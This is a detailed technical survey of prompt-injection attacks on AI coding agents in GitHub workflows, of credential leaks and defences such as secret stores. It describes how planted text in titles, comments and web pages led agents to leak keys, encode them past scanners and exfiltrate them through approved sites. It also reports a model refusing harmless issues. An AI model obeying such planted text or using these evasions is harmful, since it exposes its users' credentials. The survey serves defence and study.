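Aikido, another security company, had described one of the first verified cases of prompt injection compromising GitHub workflows. Guan went further and used one pattern against products from three vendors. Guan called the pattern Comment and Control, after "command and control", the channel an attacker uses to steer hijacked computers. Here the channel is GitHub. Guan began with an Anthropic product, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on products from Google and GitHub. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* dates the Anthropic case to November 2025 and the GitHub case to March 2026.

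Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools, and passed on all the runner's environment variables. When Guan put instructions in a title, the agent listed the running programs' environment variables and posted the result, including the Anthropic key and the GitHub token, as a security finding on the pull request. The same output went into the job's log, where few people would notice it.

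Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for severity, and paid a $100 bounty. It said that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", although the tool reads strangers' pull requests. It added warnings to the documentation and blocked the one command that Guan had used to list processes. Guan objected that other commands can read the same information. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan did not try a full bypass after the fix.

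Instructions in a GitHub issue's title and comments made the agent in Google's Gemini CLI Action post its own API key publicly. Google paid a $1,337 bounty for the report. SecurityWeek reports that Google fixed the flaw by adding more warnings to the agent's standing instructions, and that the agent kept the same tools.

That action already had several defences, which Fendley and colleagues examine. The workflow's prompt labelled the outsider's text as untrusted. The harness allowed only a short list of commands, including ones to display and search files, and ran each in a cleaned environment. But the harness process still had the key in its own environment, and the allowed commands could display that process's environment file. To get past the model's safety rules, the planted text asked for routine diagnostics on an authentication bug and never mentioned secrets.

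GitHub's Copilot agent, which takes on issues and proposes code, was the best protected of the three products. Someone on the project must assign it an issue, so Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment beside a harmless request. The harness removed sensitive variables from the shell it opened for the agent, but the harness process and an MCP server on the same machine kept theirs, and the agent could list them. GitHub scanned the agent's changes for strings that looked like tokens, but found none because the agent had encoded the list. A firewall limited the agent to approved sites, but these included GitHub, where the agent has to deliver its work. The agent therefore sent out the encoded list as a file in a pull request. Guan downloaded and decoded the file and found four credentials from the MCP server's environment.

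GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue without significant risk and saying that it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with the environment filter's code, recovered from the product, as evidence that GitHub had meant to prevent this exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but still described the exposure as a known design limitation that it was looking for ways to restrict.

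According to trackr.live, none of the three vendors issued a CVE, the public number that identifies a vulnerability. Many companies decide what to update by checking their software against lists of CVEs, which would have missed these flaws.

### A file reader outside the sandbox

Anthropic had built stronger protection into claude-code-action. If users without write access could start the agent, its shell ran in a sandbox with a cleaned set of environment variables. In June 2026 Microsoft showed that the agent's file-reading tool had neither protection. The tool ran inside the harness's process, so when the agent used it to read the current process's environment file, it returned the harness's environment variables, including the Anthropic API key.

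Microsoft's researchers still had to get the key past the model and GitHub's secret scanning. They presented the task as a compliance review and asked the model to omit the key's first few characters, which identify it as an Anthropic key. The model complied, and the scanner did not recognise the rest. An attacker could recover the full key by adding the well-known prefix back. Depending on the workflow's settings, the key could leak through a web request, a comment or the job's log.

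Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128. The file-reading tool now refuses to open some sensitive files in the directory where Linux describes running processes. This closes the route Microsoft used, but it blocks only the files on a list, and the key is still in the harness's environment.

Microsoft's search for the flaw suggests that such gaps are hard to spot. Its researchers first had an AI model probe a working runner from the outside for an hour, and it found nothing. They found the flaw after they gave the model the action's source code and the obfuscated code of the library beneath it, and directed the search themselves. An attacker could do the same, because the code is available to anyone.

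### Copies in files, and output that becomes a command

A runner can also hold a token outside its environment variables. *GitInject* (2026) tested attacks on working GitHub pipelines and found a copy of the job's token inside the project folder. Checkout, the standard step that downloads the project at the start of a job, writes the token into the project's Git settings, encoded but not encrypted. A review agent based on OpenAI's Codex ran in a sandbox that let it read those settings, and text planted in a pull request's description made it reveal the token in a comment.

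Cleaning the environment would not have protected the token, because the checkout step had saved it to a file. The remedy is a checkout option that stops the step from saving the token. This is better than a filter because it does not depend on recognising the attack.

*GitInject* also reports that an issue asking agents based on Claude and Gemini to encode and post the token did not work, and that current models resisted such requests more often in issues than in pull requests. Guan's attack on Gemini had succeeded through an issue, so the resistance probably depends on the request's wording and the model's version.

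Removing an agent's tools does not always help either, because a workflow can act on what the model writes. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's own workflow templates. A model summarises each new issue, and the next step, which has the job's token, pastes the summary into a shell command that posts it as a comment. If an attacker gets the model to include the right characters in its summary, the shell will run part of the summary as a command. The model needs no tools or access to the token for this. In a Google workflow, a later job used Gemini's output to set labels on issues, and Google changed the workflow after the researchers reported the problem.

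### An approved website as a way out

Elad Meged of Novee Security disclosed flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in late July 2026, and presented the complete attacks at the Black Hat conference in August. In all three, according to Witts (2026) in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, one part of the product marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that mark to do more than the first part had checked for. A single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise an automated workflow, according to Underhill (2026) in *Black Hat 2026*.

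One of the flaws in Claude Code made it possible to leak data through an approved website. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages normally asks for permission, but Anthropic had approved some sites in advance, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that the approval covered the whole domain, including model repositories that an attacker controls.

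According to the advisory in GitLab's database, Hugging Face counts requests for certain files in a model repository as downloads. Planted text can make the agent request the attacker's files in a pattern that encodes a secret, and the attacker can then read the secret from the download counts without seeing the requests. This method can leak files, environment variables or command output. It is slow, but an API key is short enough to leak this way. A monitor that searched outgoing requests for tokens would find only downloads from a well-known site.

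The flaw affected Claude Code from version 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 and has a medium severity score of 6.0. The score fits a flaw that an attacker can exploit only after getting planted text into the agent's context. Novee also had a way to do that. SC Media reports that hidden instructions in a GitHub issue could make Claude Code execute code on the runner, which put its API tokens at risk.

The Gemini CLI flaw in Novee's set had the maximum severity score of 10. It appears to be the same flaw that Google had patched in an emergency release on 24 April, which also scored 10. In *The Gemini CLI CVSS 10 Attack*, Antunovic credits Pillar Security with a full account of the attack, which began with a public issue and ended with the ability to push code to the main branch of Google's own Gemini CLI repository.

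In November 2026, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described another such chain, in the repository of OpenAI's Codex. It began with an injection into the agent that labels issues. The agent's sandbox shared a folder for temporary files with the rest of the runner. Another program had left a debugging channel open in that folder, and the attack could use it to read secrets from that program's memory. From there the researchers worked towards a backdoored release of Codex.

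### Attacks outside the laboratory

All of the findings so far come from people who reported them to the vendors. The clearest case of real harm is the compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent, in February 2026. Cline's repository used Claude Code to sort new issues. An attacker put instructions in an issue's title, obtained a token for publishing Cline's npm package, and released an unauthorised version, 2.3.0. This version was available for about eight hours and installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on about 4,000 developers' machines. Most of the people affected had only installed an update and had never used Cline's issue tracker.

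Microsoft began its own research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one, the attacker hid instructions in an HTML comment. Another took place in a fork of a large documentation project, where an AI bot could search the files, read them and open pull requests. The attacker used a fake feature request to lead the bot step by step to add an invisible image tag to a page. If someone had merged the change, the tag would have run a script in visitors' browsers and sent their session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the fork to find out which injected instructions work.

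Nakibly and Babo measured how common such attempts are. They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, most from June to September 2026, for text that GitHub hides from readers and that addresses an AI agent. They found 2,281 cases, two thirds of which were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. The earliest dates from October 2025.

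Of the 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for some other task, and 8 to change its verdict, for example to make it pass an issue it should have blocked. Nineteen of the 43 were in repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine attacks named the target agent's tools or output fields, so whoever wrote them had read the workflow first. In a July 2026 attack on Google's Gemini CLI repository, the hidden text told the agent to encode the job's token and store it under a name that looked like its normal output. Any later step that displayed that value would have leaked the token, because GitHub's log masking would not have recognised it in encoded form.

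The census counts attempted attacks, whether or not they stole anything, and it undercounts them because the search of issues and comments covered only HTML comments. It would have missed Guan's first attack, which put its instructions in plain view in a title. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers rather than criminals. Six of the 43 attacks sent their data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and the typical account behind an attack was almost three years old. But those services can receive real keys, and a project cannot tell a researcher's successful test from a theft.

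On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, some in issues that the maintainers had closed. Closing an issue does not delete its text, which remains dangerous because an agent that searches old issues for duplicates will still read it. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the item containing the attack.

### What each defence stops and what it leaves

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves |
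|---|---|---|
| Environment scrubbing | Commands that read the key from their own environment variables | Copies in the harness, in tool servers and in files, if the shell or another tool can read them |
| Secret scanning | Tokens that appear in their usual form in code, comments or logs | Tokens that the agent has encoded, split or shortened |
| Network allowlist | Connections to servers that are not on the list | Anything an attacker can read on an approved site, including comments, commits and download counts |
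| Tool restrictions | Tools and commands that the job does not need | Permitted tools that have the same effect, and later steps that act on the model's output |
| Model refusal | Open requests for a key, and many disguised ones | Requests that look like routine work, and models that refuse less often |

Secret scanning is the weakest defence because the agent can encode the key first, as it did in OpenHands. It is still useful against accidental leaks, when nobody is trying to disguise the key. A network allowlist is limited because it must permit all the access the job requires, and an agent that proposes code on GitHub must be able to write to GitHub.

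Tool restrictions slow attackers down. Fendley and colleagues tried two existing methods for generating attacks automatically. Both produced attacks that persuaded some of the models, but neither got past the command restrictions in the actions from Google and Qwen. JAW got past them with every model tested, after an average of between two and six attempts. When the researchers withheld information from JAW about which tool calls the harness would carry out, it failed in four of nine combinations of action and model. A restriction therefore protects best against attackers who do not know about it, but on public repositories most will soon find out, because they can read the workflow and often the agent's code.

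The results for model refusal are more encouraging, though none of the attacks had been adapted to the models. Nakibly and Babo gave the 43 attacks from their census to five current models, using mock tools that carried nothing out. Four never followed the hidden instructions. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, followed them in eight attacks, including four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. A team that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to pick a small, fast model, so the model that did worst in this test is a likely choice.

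Refusals can also stop an agent's work. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and still gave none to six of those after the researchers removed the hidden text. That might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disable a project's issue agent.

A filter that removes HTML comments before the agent reads an issue is easy to add. With the comments removed, none of the five models carried out any of the 43 attacks. The filter also deletes the notes that projects leave for their own agents, and it doesn't remove instructions in visible text. Detecting attacks by their content is harder. In the last automated step of the census, a strong model labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 turned out to be real. Because attacks are so rare, a filter that blocked everything the model flagged would mostly block harmless issues.

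Fendley and colleagues recommend limiting who can start the agent, giving it only the credentials and tools it needs, and restricting its network access and what it can publish. Microsoft advises teams to follow Meta's Rule of Two, use a separate key for each workflow, and monitor each key at the provider for use from unfamiliar addresses. A separate key can still be stolen, but it limits what the thief can reach, and the team can revoke it without breaking other jobs.

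Most of the vendors' fixes blocked one route to the secret, whether a command, a set of files, or a kind of request that the model should now distrust. The checkout option instead removes the copy. Teams can likewise keep publishing tokens and cloud keys out of any job that reads strangers' text. The model's own API key is harder to remove. In the workflows that Guan and Microsoft attacked, the harness needed that key to call the model, so the key stayed on the runner for as long as the agent was working.

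## 2026: experiments on how often models give secrets up

The reports on Devin, Copilot and the other agents show that planted text can make an agent leak a key, but most describe only a few attempts. To estimate how often this happens, researchers repeat an attack many times, usually with a fake secret, and count the leaks. The results vary so much with the attacker's wording that a leak rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attack.

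### A baseline from June 2025

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated banking agent in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*. While working on an ordinary request from its user, the agent read planted instructions to email some of the user's personal data to an attacker. It had already seen these data during the task, much as a coding agent comes across keys. The experiment used 16 tasks and four versions of the planted instructions, which covered the user's password, other data, or both.

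Most of the six models leaked something in about 20% of cases, and Llama 4 did so in 40%. In a larger set of 48 tasks, the average was about 15%. These figures count a leak of any sensitive item, but the models leaked passwords much less often than other data. When the planted text asked only for the password, every model except Llama 4 withheld it every time. When the text asked for the other data without the password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent it in 93% of cases.

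That protection weakened when the request mixed the password with other items. With one other item, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 3 of 16 tasks and Llama 4 in 2. With two, most of the models leaked it at least occasionally. Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training made the models more cautious about the word "password". If so, the models were responding more to the word than to the act of sending private data to a stranger. Such training would be a weak protection for an API key, because an attacker can call the key something else.

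### Why planted text passes for the user's

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested a setup closer to that of a coding agent. They gave an agent a shell and a local .env file and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained a hidden, fake user command to send the file to an outside server. They ran 100 attacks and counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded the file.

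Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models, from the small open model gpt-oss-20b to GPT-5. The plain command succeeded in 26% of attempts on gpt-oss-20b and in 0% to 2% on the others. They then added a passage, written to look like the model's own reasoning, that concluded the request was acceptable. The success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on all the models.

The explanation involves the role markers that chat software adds to each stretch of text to label it as, for example, user input, tool output or the model's own reasoning. Developers train models to obey the user and to treat tool output as information only. To test whether a model keeps track of these markers internally, Ye and colleagues built probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role it assigns to each word. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in each role's markers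 in turn, so that only the markers differed.

They then took real user messages and wrapped them in the markers for tool output. In the four open models they examined, the probes still rated the text as 76% to 88% likely to be the user's, and at most 20% likely to be tool output. The models had largely ignored the markers and relied on the text's style, which an attacker can choose even without being able to change the markers.

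To link this to leaks, Ye and colleagues put one fixed request for a file into 212 different framings and sampled 1,000 attempts. The success rate was 2% in the group that the probes rated least like user text and 70% in the group rated most like it. A framing could also raise the success rate for some other reason, but two other results support their interpretation. Success fell from 61% to 10% when they rewrote the forged reasoning in a different style but kept its argument. It hardly changed when they kept the style and made the argument absurd (60%, compared with 63% for a plausible argument).

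Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist the plain attacks mainly because they have learned to recognise familiar ones, not because they identify where the text came from. More training of that kind has a drawback, since a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will treat its user's requests the same way. This may be why Claude Opus 5.5 failed to answer some harmless GitHub issues in Nakibly and Babo's test. The probes need access to a model's internals, so the evidence for this explanation comes from open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, not from GPT-5 itself.

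### The same leak in different words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) kept the attacker's goal the same but varied how it was presented. They gave an agent a fake session token and a policy against sending it anywhere except one trusted server, then asked it to summarize a web page. The agent's tools were mock versions that recorded requests without sending them. Each trial paired a clean page with a poisoned one and counted as a success only if the agent kept the token private on the clean page and leaked it on the poisoned one.

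GPT-4o leaked the token in none of 200 trials with ten familiar types of attack. GPT-4o mini leaked it in 10% and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5%. Rahman and Kim then wrote pages that presented the leak as a routine technical step in the task, or made the attacker's server look like the trusted one. They also included one page with no such disguise. GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of 160 trials on this new set, including every trial with two of the pages. Four of the other five models also leaked it much more often than before. The exception was Mistral 7B, which leaked it in 26% of trials with the familiar attacks and about as often with the new pages.

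GPT-4o's confidentiality policy had very little effect on how often it leaked secrets on the disguised pages. When Rahman and Kim removed the policy, the leak rate was 38.1%, compared with 31.9% with it, a smaller difference than they saw between two runs of an identical test. GPT-4o followed the planted step because it looked like part of the job, not because the disguise persuaded it to ignore the policy.

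The page's wording mattered more. A page that otherwise worked every time succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts when it described the token as a credential. This fits the banking agents' caution about the word "password" and Ye and colleagues' view that models recognise known attacks by their surface features.

Thirteen new disguised pages that Rahman and Kim wrote by hand all failed, across 130 trials. But rewording a page that already worked often produced another that worked, so a published attack is useful to people who could not have designed it. Five rewordings of one successful page had success rates from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have had about a 96% chance of a leak.

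Rahman and Kim also tried several defences:

- A policy that forbade disclosing the token "in any form" stopped all 120 attempts on GPT-4o. A version that listed specific forbidden behaviours without that phrase let 48.8% through.
- A second model that only checked pages for such instructions flagged all 80 poisoned pages and no clean ones, but its prompt described exactly this kind of attack.
- A filter that looked for the token in outgoing requests, and could decode several common encodings, missed every leak in a simple encoding that its design had left out.
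- A list of permitted destinations blocked every leak, as did splitting the agent into a planner that never saw the page and a reader that never held the token.

The last two succeed by design, because neither has to recognise the attack or the token. The list works only where the agent has a few fixed destinations, and the attacks through GitHub and Hugging Face show how hard it is to restrict a coding agent that way.

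These rates don't describe the models of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the other models are small, and the agent took only one step. A finished product may also leak less than the model inside it. Rahman and Kim tried four disguised pages on ChatGPT and saw no leak in 48 trials. They could not tell which part of the product prevented leaks, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true leak rate as high as 7.4%.

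### The laboratories' own figures

The main source on current models is the system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that a laboratory publishes with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from 1 September 2026, gives results from two very different tests that the security company Gray Swan supplied.

The first is a fixed benchmark that Gray Swan developed with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. It has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked across many models. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, and 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most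 were between 24% and 53%.

Claude and its rivals were tested under somewhat different conditions. Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those had. The Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, but with Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cyber and biology requests, which can redirect a task to an older model. Claude Opus 4.8 answered in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs, though the success rate was about the same whichever model answered. The gap between Claude and most rivals is still too large for these differences to explain easily.

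In the second test, an automated attacker called Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts on each of the same scenarios against the new ones. Without probes, 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. When Anthropic's probes inspected tool results for planted instructions before the model acted on them, 2.05% succeeded. Only 0.3% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded without probes, so newer models are not always more resistant. Anthropic calls this set-up deliberately permissive, since a real attacker seldom gets to practise on the exact target.

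A single attempt against the same model succeeded 0.1% of the time in one test and 9.26% in the other. Updating a benchmark can also change the result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the earlier version of the Gray Swan benchmark. In September, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the rate was 4.8%. None of these rates cover stolen secrets alone, because the benchmark also includes data destruction, system compromise and unwanted payments.

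Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports that the model was similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work, had improved.

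### What happens over many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The chance passes one half at the 139th attempt.

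| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, which can be checked against published results. These include Anthropic's September figures and results VentureBeat reported for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a computer screen without safeguards.

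| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.07% (5 of 7,124 runs) | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Opus 5, coding, with probes | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 27.5% (11 of 40 scenarios) |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% (18 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

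The formula works well for a few attempts at a low success rate but overestimates the risk over long series, because it uses an average and success rates differ widely between targets. In the coding test, attacks on Opus 5 with probes succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios and failed in all 200 attempts in the other 29. More attempts of the same kind would mostly have added successes in scenarios where the attacker had already succeeded. The average understates the risk for a team whose agent resembles one of the vulnerable scenarios.

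An attacker who changes approach after each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In Rahman and Kim's experiment, a mean success rate of 52% would give 77% after two independent attempts and 89% after three. They calculated rates of 82% and 96%, because the attacker never repeats a wording that has failed. Defenders can lower the attacker's chance of success, for instance by blocking an account after a few suspicious issues.

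Dependence also matters when one planted text reaches many agents. If they all run the same model with the same settings, the text may work on a large share of them or on none. The expected number of leaks is still n times p (one leak for 200 agents at 0.5%), but the leaks come in batches. The formula, which assumes independence, then overstates the chance of any leak, and a team that relies on it may be unprepared for many keys leaking on the same day.

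### Leaks with no attacker

An agent can also expose secrets when nobody has planted instructions for it. Udinmwen (2026), in the TechRadar article *'I leaked secrets'* (22 November), describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's variables instead and exposed live passwords. According to the article, the assistant wrote that it had leaked production passwords and tokens for a human resources system after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions.

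TechRadar tagged the article with NordLayer, a security vendor, and its AI Scout product, so the account probably comes from a company with a product to sell. It also relies on the assistant's own admission, and a model's explanation of what it did can be wrong. A log of its tool calls would be better evidence. The story is plausible, because reading the environment is an ordinary way to look for a missing setting, but a single incident can't show how often this happens.

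Apiiro, another security vendor, provides better evidence of scale. When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the command, including any password in it, in a settings file. Developers have published files containing such passwords along with their code. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub repositories.

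InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that 1,122 of the secrets were in the local settings file. Another 1,160 were in the repositories' history, in shared settings files and in saved chat transcripts. The Hacker News gives 1,122 as the number of public copies of the file, not secrets, so the breakdown is less certain than the total. Some of the credentials may no longer work, as with most of the keys in MCP configuration files. The secrets leaked without any model disobeying anyone, because the harness saved what the user had approved.

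### What a lower rate is worth

There are good reasons to train models to resist injection. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was about a fifth as high against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5. A lower success rate forces attackers to make more attempts, which gives defenders more chances to notice them. Resistance also stops almost all copied attacks, and most attackers may never write their own. It also helps when an attacker tries to make the agent misuse a key without seeing it, which hiding the key does not prevent.

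Relying on the model's refusals is risky when the key is a bearer token, because a single leak is enough. An agent that refuses 199 requests and obeys the 200th has still lost the key. The defender also can't count on attempts being rare. Nakibly and Babo found few attacks overall, but someone who wants a particular project's publishing token can choose how many issues to open.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. The difference between a 0.1% rate and a 5% rate matters a great deal when a team is choosing between two models for the same job. It matters much less when the team is deciding whether to keep a long-lived key in the agent's environment, because even at 0.1%, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Resistance to injection also doesn't protect a password that the harness saves to a file. Taking the key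 out of the agent's reach protects it from both injection and being saved this way.

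## Fetching a secret from a store at the moment of use

Server teams have used secret stores since the 2010s to keep keys out of code and configuration files. A store can also keep a key away from an AI agent, but only if the agent doesn't control the program that fetches the key. Many products sold for this purpose fetch the key and then put it straight back into the agent's environment.

### From servers to agents

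HashiCorp released the first version of Vault in April 2015. In *HashiConf 2018 Keynote*, co-founder Dadgar (2018) said the company had built Vault to manage its own passwords, API keys and certificates. At launch, HashiCorp listed encrypted storage, policies on who may read what, and a log of every request, including failed ones, among its features. According to HashiCorp's *Securing container secrets*, the aim is for a secret to be in plain text only in the memory of the code that needs it.

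Cloud providers run similar services. Google Cloud's *Best practices* advise developers to have the program call the store directly instead of passing secrets through files or environment variables. An early draft of OWASP's *Secrets Management Cheat Sheet* gives another reason for a central store. When many services share one secret, a team has trouble working out which of them leaked it.

Server programs usually read their secrets once, at start-up. Google Cloud describes this as typical, and Masaryk University's *Secrets Management In a Software Development Lifecycle* summarises OWASP guidance in which an application also requests its credentials when it starts. Fetching a key only for the request that needs it is more useful when an agent works for hours on text from strangers.

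OWASP now has a separate list of risks for MCP, and the first is exposed tokens and secrets, which attackers may retrieve through prompt injection. Many organisations have not given their agents separate credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% run agents on shared API keys.

### The pattern step by step

Suppose an agent answers customers' questions about invoices and needs a key for the billing service. In the usual arrangement, the key is in the environment from the start:

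```
key = environment["BILLING_KEY"]

get_invoice(number):
    return request(BILLING_SERVICE, number, key)
```

To read the key at the moment of use, the developer moves the function into a separate program, the tool, whose environment holds only the secret's name:

```
secret_name = environment["BILLING_SECRET_NAME"]

get_invoice(number):
    stop unless number is a valid invoice number
    session = store.log_in(proof_of_identity())
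    key     = store.read(secret_name, session)
    reply   = request(BILLING_SERVICE, number, key)
    discard key and session
    return invoice_fields(reply)
```

A request then goes through these steps:

1. The model asks for an invoice by its number, and the harness passes the request to the tool.
2. The tool proves its identity to the store, ideally with a signed identity token.
3. The store checks whether its policy lets this tool read this secret, and logs the read.
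4. The tool makes one request with the key and discards it.
5. The agent receives the invoice, without the key.

The model can choose only the invoice number. If it could also choose the secret's name, an attacker could use planted text to make it request a different secret. If it could choose the address, the attacker could have the key sent to them. The tool returns only selected fields because a raw reply or an error message may repeat the request, including the key.

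*Sensitive data & secrets*, a guide from the security vendor Arcjet, recommends that the environment hold at most a reference to a secret, and presents this as a correction to the Twelve-Factor App.

| | Environment variable | Read at the moment of use |
|---|---|---|
| How long the value is readable | From program start to program end | During each request, and until the computer reuses that memory |
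| Which processes can read it | The harness, every program that inherits it, and usually any other program of the same user | The tool, and programs with the right to inspect its memory |
| What the agent's shell can find | The key | At most the secret's name |
| Record of reads | None | An entry in the store's log |

If the agent works for eight hours and makes 20 billing requests of half a second each, the environment variable is readable for all eight hours and the fetched key for about 10 seconds. The shorter time helps against crash reports and against malware that copies the environment once, as Shai-Hulud did. It helps much less against prompt injection, because an attacker who controls the agent can choose when the key is in memory by making the agent request an invoice. The key is then safe only if no process under the model's direction can read the tool's memory or log in to the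 store as the tool.

### Why the reader must be separate

A store identifies a program by the proof of identity that the program presents. If the agent's shell can present the same proof as the tool, the store will release the secret to both. Planted text can then make the agent fetch the secret through the shell, and the log will record an ordinary read by an authorised program.

This happens easily on a developer's own computer. For local work, Google Cloud recommends a login command that saves credentials in a file, where Google's software libraries find them automatically. The agent's shell runs as the same user, so the agent can write a short script that reads any secret the developer's login can read. On Google's cloud machines, the libraries get credentials from the metadata address instead, and the agent's shell can often reach that address too.

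DefinIT's *From secrets to systems* (2026) compares two ways to connect an agent to Vault. A developer can teach the agent to use Vault's command-line program, or put an MCP server between the agent and Vault. Both can do the same jobs, but the MCP server holds the Vault login without sharing it with the model, and offers the model a fixed set of operations.

A separate server doesn't protect a secret if one of those operations returns it. According to HashiCorp's *What is the Vault MCP server?*, the company's server gives the model tools to list, read and write secrets. HashiCorp's *Connect AI agents to Vault using the MCP server* warns that secret values may reach the model, and advises giving the server a dedicated token limited to what the agent needs. The server is useful for administering Vault, but an agent that reads untrusted text should not have a tool that returns secrets, because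 an attacker can plant text that tells the agent to use it.

*Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, by Lynch and Panchal, describes a design closer to the pattern. A user logs in to a web application and receives a signed token. The agent's program exchanges it for a second token, which names both the user and the agent, and passes this to a separate tool server. The tool server presents the second token to Vault. Vault checks which agent requested the token and which tool it is for, and uses the user's groups to decide what to allow. The tool server then gets a temporary database login, runs the query and returns only the results. Vault logs the user's name and only a hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of the password.

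The agent's program holds the second token before the tool server does, and Vault's checks would accept it from either one. The design is sound as long as the model can only choose among tools. If a developer gave the model a shell that could read the agent program's memory or files, planted text could get the model to log in to Vault directly with the token, unless the network blocked the agent from reaching Vault.

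How much separation a team gets depends on the boundary between the agent and the tool.

| Boundary | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process, same user | The agent's commands no longer inherit the key | The agent can often read the tool's environment and login files, and can edit its code |
| Separate user | The agent can't open the tool's environment, memory or private files | The agent can run commands as administrator, or can edit a script that the tool runs |
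| Separate container | The tool also has its own files and list of processes | The containers share a folder or a cloud identity, or the agent can control the container software |
| Separate machine | The agent has no local route to the tool's memory or files | The agent's machine holds a login that the store accepts |

For an agent with a shell, the minimum effective protection is a separate user account. A container protects the key only if the key is kept outside it, as the CAI case showed. In the attack on OpenAI's Codex repository, a shared temporary folder made the sandbox ineffective. The file reader in claude-code-action shows why every tool needs checking, not only the shell.

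### The first credential

The tool has to prove its identity to the store. If the proof is a password, the team has replaced several secrets with one that opens the store, and still has to keep that one somewhere. Lynch and Panchal's design still has such a secret, because the agent's program uses a fixed client secret, in effect an application's password, when it exchanges the user's token.

Google Cloud prefers credentials that the platform supplies, because the team then has no extra secret to store. The cloud provider knows which machine or container it started and can confirm its identity. Otsuka and colleagues note that Vault 1.21 accepts SPIFFE identities, a standard kind of short-lived credential for running programs. They add that such credentials identify a process but don't guarantee what it will do next.

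If no platform can confirm the tool's identity to the store, the tool's login can go in a file that only the tool's user account can open. The login is still a stored secret, but the agent's user account can't read it, and the store can restrict the login to fetching one secret.

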